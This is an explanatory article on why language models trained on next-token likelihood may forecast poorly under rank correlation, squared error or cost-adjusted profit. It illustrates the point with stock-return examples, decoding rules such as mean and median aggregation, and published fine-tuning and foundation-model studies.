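# Using language models trained on next-token likelihood for ranked, numerical and cost-adjusted prediction

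## What next-token training optimises and what the three measures ask for

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train the model on very large collections of writing, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. People also use trained models to rank job applicants, grade essays from 1 to 5, estimate the probability of an election outcome, or predict tomorrow's return on a share so that a fund can trade on it. They judge the answers by whether the order was right, the numbers were close or the decisions were profitable, none of which is measured in pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text.

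Objective mismatch means training a model on one measure and using it for another, when improving the first does not necessarily improve the second. Stock return forecasts are convenient for studying it because investors judge the same forecasts by all three measures (order, size and profit). Much the same reasoning applies to essay grades and election odds.

### How a model comes to print a number

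The unit of text is the token, which may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the prompt "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Behind those figures lies a raw score $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

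$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. It can take the most likely token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The program can also divide every score by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax. A $\tau$ below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely, bringing sampling closer to greedy decoding.

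Training uses the same probabilities. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The training loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the tokens that occurred, so lowering it is the same as raising next-token likelihood. The example model's loss at that position is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". The probabilities of the other tokens affect the loss only because all the probabilities must sum to one. The training program adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average, then moves on to more text.

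The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science, with cross-entropy falling to roughly 1.7. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct next token was about 18%.

Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of training after pretraining. Instruction tuning applies the same cross-entropy loss to examples of requests and good responses, and alignment then trains the model towards responses that people preferred. Developers often use reinforcement learning for alignment, with a reward signal adjusting the model based on the answers it produces. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that they also use it to improve mathematical reasoning and the use of software tools. The weights of a commercial chat model therefore reflect more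 than next-token likelihood, but no stage of this standard training compares a forecast with the price that the market later reached.

Numbers get no special treatment. A model prints 1.23 as a string of tokens, "1", ".", "2", "3", and the probability of the number is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each conditional on what came before. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, write this as

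$$p(t_1, \dots, t_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

where $x$ is the input and $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the tokens of the number. With invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.3 for the four tokens, the model gives 1.23 a probability of about 8.6%. In this way it holds a whole distribution over numbers, though a user who asks once sees a single draw from it.

Model families split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models use one token per digit, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every string of one to three digits. A return of 0.012 takes five tokens under the single-digit scheme and can take three under the other. Older vocabularies were less regular. Singh and Strouse (2024) note in *Tokenization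 counts* that GPT-3's vocabulary has a token for 710 but none for 711. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cuts long numbers into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7 instead of the conventional 1, 234 and 567.

Whatever the scheme, the loss contains no measure of distance between numbers. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) objects that standard cross-entropy rewards only exact matches and treats all wrong numeric tokens alike. Suppose the true value is 0.012 and two models that predict one digit at a time have reached the last digit. One splits its probability evenly between 2 and 3, the other between 2 and 9. Both incur a loss of 0.69, but the first model's two candidate values average 0.0125 and the second's average 0.0155, so the error of the average is seven times as large for the second. An error in the tenths digit can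 also incur the same loss as one in the thousandths digit. Song and Bahri raise the same objection but do not think it fatal, since a model can learn from enough numerical examples which digit strings are close in value.

In *When Reasoning Fails*, Sodha (2025) prompted language models to forecast the "expected" return of each of a set of Indian shares as a decimal, with 0.012 standing for +1.2%. In statistics, an expected return is the probability-weighted average of all possible returns. Ordinary decoding does not compute this average. It continues the prompt, and the number it produces may reflect what people in the training text tend to write when asked for an expected return.

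### Three ways to mark the same forecast

Investors call a set of stocks on one date $t$ a cross-section. For each stock $i$, the model produces a score $s_{i,t}$, and we later observe the realised return $y_{i,t}$.

The rank information coefficient, or rank IC, concerns order alone. Sort the $n$ stocks by score, sort them again by realised return, and let $d_{i,t}$ be the difference between the two positions of stock $i$. Lin, Su and Yang (2026), in *LambdaRankIC*, define the measure as the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation of the two lists of ranks, computed for each period and averaged over time. Without ties it comes to

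$$\rho_t = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_{i,t}^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \text{rank IC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \rho_t$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of test dates. A perfect order scores 1, a reversed one −1, and random guessing averages 0. If a model ranks five stocks 1 to 5 and they finish 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the correlation is 0.8. If instead only the top and the bottom stock trade places, it drops to −0.6, because the formula squares the displacement.

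The reported rank IC depends on a few conventions. *Which Past Matters?* (2026) gives tied stocks the average of their ranks and drops any cross-section with fewer than twenty valid stocks. Its tables also multiply correlations by 100, so an entry of 1.90% means a correlation of 0.019, not a return of 1.9%. Sodha reports one minus the rank IC, so lower is better.

Investors like this measure because they can act on a ranking even when they can predict little about the size of returns. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best machine-learning models explained only around 0.5% of the variation in monthly returns out of sample. An investor can still sort stocks into tenths, buy the top tenth and sell the bottom one. *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (2026) adds that stock returns have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are far more common than a bell curve would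 predict, and that ranks keep a few of them from swamping the result. However, ranks also ignore the size of each return, so a stock that finished first with +20% counts exactly as much as one that finished first with +2%.

Calibrated-value error brings size back in. A model's raw scores may sit on any scale, so Sodha first standardises them within each date and then gives them the average $\mu_{\text{train}}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ of returns in the training data. The error is the mean squared difference from what happened:

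$$\tilde{s}_{i,t} = \mu_{\text{train}} + \sigma_{\text{train}}\,\frac{s_{i,t}-\bar{s}_t}{\operatorname{sd}(s_t)}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\left(\tilde{s}_{i,t}-y_{i,t}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{s}_t$ and $\operatorname{sd}(s_t)$ are the average and standard deviation of that date's scores, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Because misses are squared, one miss of ten percentage points adds as much to the error as a hundred misses of one point. Doubling every raw score does not change the error, since standardisation cancels the doubling. The error does depend on the relative spacing of the scores, whereas rank IC uses only their order. "Calibrated" here means that the scores are on the scale of returns, which does not guarantee that stocks with a forecast of 1% earn 1% on average.

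Net profit depends on what somebody does with the forecast. Let $w_{i,t-1}$ be the position in stock $i$ carried over from the day before, as a fraction of capital. It is positive for a stock the investor owns and negative for a short position, in which the investor has borrowed the stock and sold it in the hope of buying it back for less. Sodha's formula for the day's profit is

$$\Pi_t = \sum_i w_{i,t-1}\,y_{i,t} \;-\; \text{turnover}_t \cdot \frac{c}{10{,}000} \;-\; \frac{b}{10{,}000}\sum_i \max(0, -w_{i,t-1})$$

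The formula multiplies position by return, then subtracts the amount traded times the cost of trading and a fee for the borrowed shares. Both $c$, the one-way trading cost, and $b$, the daily borrowing fee, are in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The trading cost covers brokerage, transaction tax and slippage, which is the gap between the price an investor hoped for and the price they got.

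Suppose a fund puts all its capital into one share and sells short an equal amount of another. The first rises 0.8% and the second 0.3%, so the gross profit is 0.5%. Opening the two positions is a turnover of 2, which costs 0.20% at 10 basis points, and borrowing at 2 basis points costs another 0.02%, leaving 0.28%. If the next forecast reverses the ranking of the two shares, the fund has to trade twice as much to switch its positions, which costs 0.40%.

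The forecast affects that formula only through the positions, which a trading rule sets. Sodha's rule buys equal amounts of the highest-scoring stocks, shorts equal amounts of the lowest-scoring ones and ignores the rest. Two forecasts that agree on those two groups earn the same money under this rule, even if they order the remaining stocks differently. A forecast whose top group changes every day runs up trading costs that neither rank IC nor squared error measures. *AlphaSchema* (2026), which also averages a daily rank IC over its test days, states that its predictive metrics exclude transaction costs.

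### One correct forecast, four answers

These differences can matter even when a forecast has all its probabilities right, as an invented example shows. Asset A returns −1% with probability 0.9 and +20% with probability 0.1. Asset B returns +0.5% for certain. Buying and later selling either asset (a round trip) costs 0.6%. Assume that the model has all of these figures exactly right.

| Reading of the forecast | Asset A | Asset B | Which looks better |
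|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest return | −1% | +0.5% | B |
| Mean return | +1.1% | +0.5% | A |
| Chance of finishing first | 10% | 90% | B |
| Mean return after costs | +0.5% | −0.1% | A; B is not worth buying |

Greedy decoding prints −1% for A, which is the right answer if the aim is to name the exact outcome as often as possible. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, point out more generally that the likeliest answer suits an exact-match test and that other measures call for other summaries, such as the mean or the median. For squared error the best single forecast is the mean, 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 20 = 1.1, even though +1.1% never happens. Forecasting −1% gives an expected squared error of 44.1 (in squared percentage points), and forecasting +1.1% gives 39.7.

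With only two assets, the rank correlation on any date is either 1 or −1. Ranking B first is right nine times in ten, so its expected correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while ranking A first gives −0.8. A forecaster who wants a high rank IC should therefore rank B first, even though A has the higher mean. A trader who cares about average profit should instead buy A, which clears its costs by half a percentage point on average, and should not buy B, even though B never falls. After costs, A loses 1.6% nine times out of ten and makes 19.4% the tenth time, but net profit as defined above does not account for this risk.

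Sampling a single answer does not give the mean either. Sampling at the model's own probabilities produces −1% nine times in ten and +20% otherwise. At a temperature of 0.5, a fairly ordinary setting, the chance of +20% falls from 10% to about 1.2%, assuming the two strings differ at their first token. A user who averaged many answers sampled at that temperature would get about −0.7% and conclude that A loses money.

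The example also shows that likelihood and profit can be only loosely related. Suppose a second model assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to A's two outcomes. Its expected cross-entropy is 0.346, against 0.325 for the correct model, and a gap of 0.02 could easily go unnoticed in an average over trillions of tokens. But its mean for A is +0.05%, or −0.55% after costs, so a trader following it would miss the only trade worth making.

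How much of this applies to real markets depends on how lopsided returns are. If A and B had independent, bell-shaped returns, the mean, median and most likely value would coincide for each asset, and the asset with the higher mean would also be more likely to finish first. Only costs would then make the readings differ. Sodha argues that rare extremes dominate the losses on one-day returns, which makes A more realistic than it looks, although the mean and median would still coincide if the tails were equally fat on both sides.

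### The claim

Sodha claims that training on next-token likelihood does not optimise rank correlation, squared error on calibrated returns, or profit after costs. Sodha also claims that adjusting a model's outputs afterwards, by standardising them, pulling in the extremes (winsorisation) or averaging them with another model's scores (blending), closes only part of the gap and cannot replace training on an objective that matches the financial one.

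The first part of the claim, read literally, is hard to dispute, because the cross-entropy formula contains no ranks, distances or costs. This alone is not a criticism, since a model can do well on a measure it was not trained to optimise. In the two-asset case, someone with access to the model's full distribution could calculate every row of the table with simple arithmetic. The criticism also depends on the assumption that a model trained on text will not have the right probabilities for something like tomorrow's returns, or that its users will never see them. Sodha presents this as a hypothesis that fits the results. The study compared finished models, whereas a direct test would require training one model under two different objectives.

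Conventional forecasting models in finance have a similar mismatch. Lin and colleagues complain that researchers train these models to minimise squared error on returns and then judge them by rank IC. The gap is wider for a pretrained language model, because its loss is defined on text rather than on returns.

The second part of the claim is more open to argument, and depends largely on whether the user has the model's whole distribution or only the number it printed. A user who has the whole distribution for asset A can compute the mean, compare it with the cost of trading and buy. If the user has only the printed −1%, rescaling or capping it will not recover the one-in-ten chance of +20%.

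## When likelihood training would be enough, and where it falls short

A defender of likelihood training can reply that a perfect model of the outcomes would serve all three measures, whatever loss produced it. Suppose outcomes $y$ follow a true distribution $p$ and the model states $q$. Its expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

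The entropy is the uncertainty of the outcome itself, which no forecaster can reduce. The divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. For the asset with a 10% chance of a 20% gain, the correct model's loss of 0.325 was all entropy, and the loss of the model that put the chance at 5% was higher by 0.021, the divergence. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) defines a score as strictly proper when only the true distribution achieves the best expected value, and cross-entropy meets that definition.

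The argument still holds when numbers are split into tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the token losses for "1.23" add up to the negative log-probability of the whole number. The loss ignores how far apart two numbers are, but at the optimum this doesn't matter because the user can account for distance afterwards.

As in the two-asset example, the true distribution then gives both the mean and the most profitable position after costs. For rank IC, the best order sorts stocks by expected rank. A stock's expected rank depends on its chance of beating each of the others, so the model has to supply a joint distribution over the stocks, not just one for each stock.

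This is a good argument, but it assumes a lot. The training data have to be draws of the outcome the user cares about, the model has to get very close to the optimum, and somebody has to apply the right decision rule to its predictions.

### Regression with digit tokens

Song and Bahri studied the case where the model has the right training data. They attached a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to an ordinary network that turns the inputs into features. The Transformer outputs the answer digit by digit. They trained it from random weights, with no pretraining on text, using cross-entropy on the digits of the true answers.

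Their theory concerns numbers between 0 and 1 written in binary. With $k$ bits there are $2^k$ equal bins, and each further bit halves the bin. Assume that the model can represent any distribution over the bins and that training finds the one with the highest likelihood. The result is then a histogram, and for $N$ independent draws from a smooth density $f$ its expected squared error, added up over the interval, is approximately

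$$\frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy \;+\; \frac{2^k}{N}$$

The left term is the error from treating the density as flat within each bin, and it falls fourfold with every added bit. The right term is noise from having too few draws per bin, and it doubles with every added bit. With 16,384 draws from a truncated bell curve, the best choice is about five bits, or 32 bins. Ten bits would give more than twenty times the error by the same formula. Strict propriety guarantees the right answer in the limit of unlimited data, and the formula gives some idea of how many draws it takes to get close. Returns are harder still, because each stock on each date provides only one draw, so a model can learn the distribution behind it only by pooling draws from similar stocks and dates.

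With only 1,024 draws and more than nine bits, the digit model's error was well below the formula's prediction, whereas the error of a conventional histogram model with one output per bin followed the formula closely. Song and Bahri suspect that the network or its training procedure favours smooth distributions and so fits less noise. If so, the network can learn something about which numbers are close together, even though the loss does not encode it.

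They then compared the digit model with a conventional model, which outputs a single number and is trained on a loss such as squared error. Both used the same kind of feature network. They scored the models by Kendall's tau, which, like Spearman's correlation, compares two orderings and equals 1 when they agree. On synthetic functions with about 100,000 training points and five inputs, the digit model scored 0.896 and the conventional one 0.891. With twenty inputs, the scores were 0.861 and 0.868. On real datasets with up to 10,000 training points, the digit model had the higher tau in most tasks, in a few by more than 0.3. Even with about ten training points, the conventional model sometimes did worse because its outputs were numerically unstable.

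This is fairly strong evidence that cross-entropy on digits does not by itself prevent good ordering. But a tau near 0.9 means the inputs almost determine the answer, which is far from true of stock returns. The model also used one token per digit and could print only valid numbers, and commercial language models meet those conditions only approximately. Song and Bahri did not study models that write out reasoning before the number, or the effect of reinforcement learning.

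They also found that when the printed number includes an exponent, a tiny probability on a wrong exponent can produce an answer thousands of times too large. Averaging more samples then made the error worse, because each extra sample was another chance to draw an outlier. Training the model to print the number several times and taking a majority vote on each digit reduced the error substantially.

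### What people write and what happens

Log loss is strictly proper, so its expected value is lowest only when the model predicts the distribution that generated its training data. For a pretrained language model those data are text, so even a perfect model would forecast returns the way writers do. It might do better at continuing a table of past returns, because the next entry in such a table usually records what happened.

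Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tested Qwen3-32B, a chat model with publicly available weights. They gave it the last twelve monthly returns of S&P 500 companies, without names or dates to limit look-ahead contamination, and asked for the next month's return. Across 51,724 forecasts from 2016 to 2024, each extra percentage point in the latest month's return raised the forecast by 0.39 points, whereas the actual next-month return was about 0.05 points lower. The forecasts had a weak negative relationship with actual returns. Prompting did not eliminate the model's extrapolation. Telling it that it was a sophisticated rational investor increased the effect from 0.39 to 0.43 points, and explicitly warning it against extrapolation reduced the effect only to 0.23.

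Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on realised returns from 2001 to 2011, using 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop. In the test years, the weight on the latest month changed to −0.12, and the slope of realised returns on forecasts rose from −0.074 to 0.136. Such fine-tuning ordinarily keeps the cross-entropy loss, so new data seem to have been enough to correct the sign, without a loss that measures rank or distance.

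Tuning only partly repaired the forecasts. If they were true conditional means, the slope would be close to 1. The tuned forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation left after removing company and month averages. Their average also rose from 1.1% a month, which had matched the realised average, to 2.9%. The quartiles of the tuned forecasts are 1%, 2% and 3%, and Gao and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the model may have been producing a likely round number rather than the mean.

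They attribute the extrapolation to financial journalism, analyst reports and investment forums in the pretraining text, possibly reinforced by human raters during alignment. They tested only the finished chat model, so they cannot separate the effects of pretraining and alignment. Their other experiment suggests that financial text is not the whole explanation. They showed the model 40 values of an artificial series and asked for the next two. In one version every value was independent noise, so past values could not help predict later ones. The model still revised its forecasts as new values arrived, and for each point of upward revision it overshot by 0.46 points on average. Fine-tuning on the correct conditional means cut this to 0.07, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

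Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, changed both the data and the objective. They built BETA, an environment in which a model looks up the prices, indicators and news available on a past date and then forecasts a stock's return over 1 to 126 trading days. They first fine-tuned models on 3,631 worked investigations, which a teacher model had written with the outcome in hand. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward based on realised returns. For a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y$ with the same sign, the reward for the forecast is

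$$s(p,y) = \frac{2\min(|p|,|y|)}{|p|+|y|}$$

and a forecast in the wrong direction earns nothing. On a scale of 0 to 100, forecasting +3% for a stock that rises 5% scores 75, and forecasting +0.5% scores 18. The main test used 396 tasks with decision dates between May 2025 and June 2026, after the training outcomes had ended.

| Forecaster | 396 selected tasks | 130 selected tasks, March–June 2026 | All 412 candidates, March–June 2026 |
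|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 54.7 | 54.2 | 35.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52.4 | 28.1 | 19.3 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 48.0 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| Trained 8B model | 47.0 | 46.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.5 | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Momentum | 42.0 | 42.5 | 28.3 |

Before training, the models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights (8B and 30B) scored 24.0 and 27.4 on the 396 tasks. About 70% of the improvement came from the supervised stage, before any reward for forecasting. But Guo and colleagues kept a task in the main test only if the evidence available at the time supported the move that followed, so selection depended partly on the outcomes. On all 412 candidate tasks from the last period, every score drops. The trained 8B model falls below momentum, a simple rule based on recent price trends, while the 30B model still leads. That comparison excludes the untrained models, so it does not show how much training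 helped on unselected tasks.

The reward may also be flawed, because it can favor forecasts that are too large. Small forecasts are often correct when the direction is uncertain, but Guo and colleagues count it as a weakness that existing models forecast moves much smaller than the real ones, with a median ratio between 0.14 and 0.44. If a stock rises 5% with probability 0.55 and otherwise falls 5%, its mean return is +0.5%. Forecasting that mean gives an expected squared error of 24.75, against 45 for a forecast of +5%. Under the BETA score, however, the forecast of +5% scores 55 on average and the correct mean scores 10.

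Around four-fifths of the gain from training came from better agreement on the size of moves. Part of this came from learning something about which stocks would move a lot, since multiplying the untrained 8B model's forecasts by the best constant raised its score only to 31.6, and using a separate constant for each horizon raised it only to 34.2. The trained model had also learned to make larger forecasts than minimizing squared error would call for. The study did not measure profit after costs.

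### Better likelihood, worse number

Even with the right data, no real model reaches the optimum, and a model that falls short of it can have a higher likelihood than another model but a larger numerical error. Suppose the true value is 1. Forecast P assigns probability 0.6 to the value 1 and 0.4 to the value 9. Forecast Q assigns 0.5 to the value 1 and 0.5 to the value 2. P has the higher likelihood, but Q's mean is closer to the true value (1.5, compared with 4.2 for P).

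| | Forecast P | Forecast Q |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Squared error of the mean | 10.24 | 0.25 |

P has the lower log loss because it puts more probability on the true value, but its squared error is about forty times as large. Developers who chose between two such models by validation loss would pick the wrong one for anyone who needs the mean. If the models reported their most likely value instead of their mean, P would be exactly right and would score better on both measures.

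Likelihood limits the error of the mean only loosely. If all values lie within a range of width $R$ and the divergence from the truth is $D$, Pinsker's inequality implies that the mean can be off by at most $R\sqrt{D/2}$. For P, the range is 8 and the divergence is 0.51, so the bound is about 4.0, and the actual error is 3.2. To guarantee a mean within 0.1 of the truth over the same range, the divergence would have to be below roughly 0.0003.

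*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses the fact that, for yes-or-no events, strictly proper losses can be written as a weighted mix of simpler losses, one for each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. Each simpler loss applies to someone who acts when the stated probability reaches $t$, and who loses $1-t$ for a missed event and $t$ for a false alarm. A model can therefore improve on the weighted mix and still lead to worse decisions at a particular user's threshold.

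Suppose a share has a 58% chance of rising and, after costs, buying is worthwhile only above 60%. A model that estimates the chance at 62% triggers a bad purchase, even though its divergence from the true probability is only 0.003. An estimate of 45% has ten times the divergence but leads to the right decision, which is not to buy.

Relabelling a model's outputs after training can remove part of its divergence. *V-ECE* (2026) treats calibration error as the extra loss that the best relabelling would eliminate. However, relabelling cannot add information. A model that gives every stock the same 51% chance of rising may be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing between them.

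Choosing the wrong decision rule, as in the two-asset example, is a separate source of error.

### How small the signal is

Some of the difficulty with returns has nothing to do with the choice of loss. If forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then knowing the forecast lowers the best achievable log loss by

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

For a correlation of 0.02, the order of magnitude researchers report for rank IC, this comes to 0.0002 nats per outcome (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The Instella-MoE model's loss of about 1.7 per token is more than eight thousand times as large. Pretraining therefore provides very little signal for learning an improvement of that size, even if the relevant prices are somewhere in the text.

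Squared error does no better than cross-entropy here. A correlation of $\rho = 0.02$ explains $\rho^2$, or 0.04%, of the variance, so a forecaster that captured all of this signal would lower the squared error only from 1 to 0.9996. Under the normal model, it takes about 40,000 independent forecasts with either loss for the average gain to reach twice its standard error. Stocks rise and fall together, so the number needed in practice is larger. This part of the problem comes from weak signal, not objective mismatch, so switching between the two losses would not fix it.

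The same arithmetic explains why sensible return forecasts vary much less than the returns themselves. If a stock's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the best forecasts at this level of skill have a standard deviation of 0.04%.

### Is it the data or the loss?

Time-series foundation models help answer this because they apply the methods of language models to series of numbers. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) concentrates on two families. Amazon's Chronos sorts values into bins, treats the bins as tokens and trains on cross-entropy. Google's TimesFM works with continuous values and trains on squared error. The paper tests both as released (zero-shot), after fine-tuning on stock returns, and as smaller versions trained from scratch only on US returns. Every model forecast next-day returns on US stocks from 2001 to 2023.

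The table gives results for models that received the previous 512 days of returns. The out-of-sample $R^2$ is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error from always forecasting zero. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, annualised and before trading costs. The portfolios buy the top tenth of stocks and sell the bottom tenth short, in equal amounts. The benchmark is CatBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees.

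| Model | Training | $R^2$ | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Stock returns | −0.03% | 6.39 |
| Chronos (large) | Zero-shot | −1.37% | 2.92 |
| Chronos (large) | Fine-tuned on returns | −1.89% | −0.32 |
| Chronos (small) | From scratch on returns | −0.59% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM (500M) | Zero-shot | −2.80% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM (500M) | Fine-tuned on returns | −146.79% | −0.73 |
| TimesFM (20M) | From scratch on returns | −14.75% | 3.61 |

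Chronos trained from scratch on stock returns had a Sharpe ratio of 5.42, compared with 2.92 for the version trained on general time series, although it used the same cross-entropy loss and had about a fifteenth as many weights. TimesFM, which is trained to minimise squared error, did worse than Chronos on both measures, including squared error, when trained on the same returns. If cross-entropy were the main obstacle, we would expect TimesFM to do better. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two families also differ in architecture, size and how they represent numbers. Song and Bahri's comparison isolates the effect of the output and its loss much better, but on problems with far more signal.

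Fine-tuning on returns did not always help. It made Chronos worse at this input length, and no fine-tuned Chronos or TimesFM model reached a Sharpe ratio above 0.07. Rahimikia and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings, and other settings might have worked better. Gao and colleagues clearly improved a language model by fine-tuning it, but their test was much easier to pass because it measured whether the forecasts pointed in the right direction, not whether they could compete with CatBoost.

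More training data improved results, even when some of it was not financial. When Rahimikia and colleagues added returns from other countries and series of company characteristics, the small TimesFM model's Sharpe ratio rose to 7.62, above the US CatBoost benchmark. Replacing the company characteristics with randomly generated series gave comparable gains. Those series contain no information about markets, so some of the benefit must come from the amount and variety of the training data.

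The zero-shot results also complicate the idea that extrapolation comes from financial writing. With only five days of history, the large Chronos model had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99, which means that its ranking was informative but backwards. Rahimikia and colleagues attribute this to the model extending recent returns when daily returns tend to reverse, much as Qwen3-32B did with monthly returns. Chronos was trained on series of numbers, not text. The broader explanation is that both models learned from data in which recent movements predicted the future better than they do for stocks.

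The Sharpe ratios need careful interpretation because they depend heavily on smaller companies. When positions are weighted by company size, CatBoost's ratio falls from 6.39 to 0.32, and that of the Chronos model trained from scratch falls from 5.42 to 1.04. The same forecasts can also score very differently on $R^2$ and Sharpe ratio. Toto, another zero-shot model in the study, had an $R^2$ of −110.78%, so its squared error was more than twice that of forecasting zero for every stock. Its equal-weighted Sharpe ratio before costs was 6.10, almost the same as CatBoost's.

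## Predicting a value: decoding rules and training for numerical error

Toto ranked stocks well, but its predicted values were far off, and such predictions are little use when the number itself matters, as with an essay grade or an expected return. The easiest way to get more accurate numbers from a language model is to change the decision rule, so that the same predicted distribution gives a different answer. Training the model on a loss that measures numerical distance takes more work but usually helps more.

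### Mode, median or mean

Lukasik and colleagues give the example of a model predicting the star rating of a keyboard review. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five stars. If these probabilities are right, the possible answers compare as follows.

| Answer | Chance of exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 40% | 1.80 | 6.00 |
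| 3 (median) | 30% | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 0% | 1.44 | 2.76 |
| One random draw | 34% | 1.80 | 5.52 |

Greedy decoding prints 5, which is the best answer only under exact match. For squared error, any answer $v$ has an expected error of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-v)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(y) + \left(\mathbb{E}[y]-v\right)^2$$

Expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the answer and the mean. The answer doesn't affect the variance, so the mean minimizes the error. For absolute error, raising the answer slightly moves it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below it. This reduces the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above the answer, so the best answer is the median.

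The last row describes a user who samples one answer at a temperature of 1. The expected squared error is then twice the outcome's variance, because the answer varies as much as the outcome does.

When a number takes several tokens, greedy decoding can miss the mode. Suppose a model gives 2.0 a probability of 0.4 and gives each of the six values from 1.1 to 1.6 a probability of 0.1. The first digit is most likely to be 1, with a probability of 0.6, so greedy decoding outputs one of those six values, although 2.0 is four times as likely as any of them.

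### Regression-aware inference

Lukasik and colleagues call their method RAIL, for regression-aware inference with language models. A program samples $K$ answers at temperature $T$ and records each answer $y_i$ with its probability $p_i$. It then takes their mean for squared error or their median for absolute error. It can also reweight the answers to imitate a different temperature $T'$, in which case the mean becomes

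$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\, y_i}{\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{T}{T'} - 1$$

Without reweighting, $\alpha$ is zero and this is a plain average. Lukasik and colleagues mostly used 16 samples with an effective temperature of ¼. This is a strong adjustment, which in the keyboard example would raise the mean from 3.2 to about 3.8 and the median from 3 to 5, which is also the mode. If the model's probabilities were right, there would be no reason to reweight. Lukasik and colleagues found it useful because the probabilities are imperfect and the samples few.

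The experiments tested three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model family, on 1,500 examples from each of two datasets. The first contains pairs of sentences that people scored for similarity from 0 to 5, and the second contains Amazon reviews with star ratings. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is in the same units as the scores.

| Measure and decision rule | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
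|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, RMSE: greedy | 1.078 | 0.685 | 0.628 |
| Similarity, RMSE: mean, effective temperature ¼ | 1.028 | 0.649 | 0.610 |
| Similarity, RMSE: plain mean, temperature 1 | 1.007 | 0.641 | 0.580 |
| Reviews, mean absolute error: greedy | 0.495 | 0.301 | 0.294 |
| Reviews, mean absolute error: median, effective temperature ¼ | 0.474 | 0.285 | 0.291 |

Lukasik and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as models grow. On the reviews, the reduction in error falls from 4% for the smallest model to 1% for the largest. On sentence similarity, the trend depends on the temperature. The reduction falls from 5% to 3% at an effective temperature of ¼, but with plain averages at temperature 1 it is 7% for the smallest model and 8% for the largest. The entropy of the sampled answers may explain the difference between the tasks, because the mean, median and mode are almost the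 same number when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Entropy fell by two-thirds between the smallest and largest models on the reviews, but only by about a seventh on sentence similarity.

These results date from 2024, and the models tested have since been replaced, so the percentages may not carry over. Users can check whether the method is worth trying by asking the same question a dozen times and seeing how much the answers vary. In the similarity test, two samples were enough to beat greedy decoding, and the gains were small after eight. Extra samples add little computation when the prompt is long and the answer is short, because the model has to process the prompt only once.

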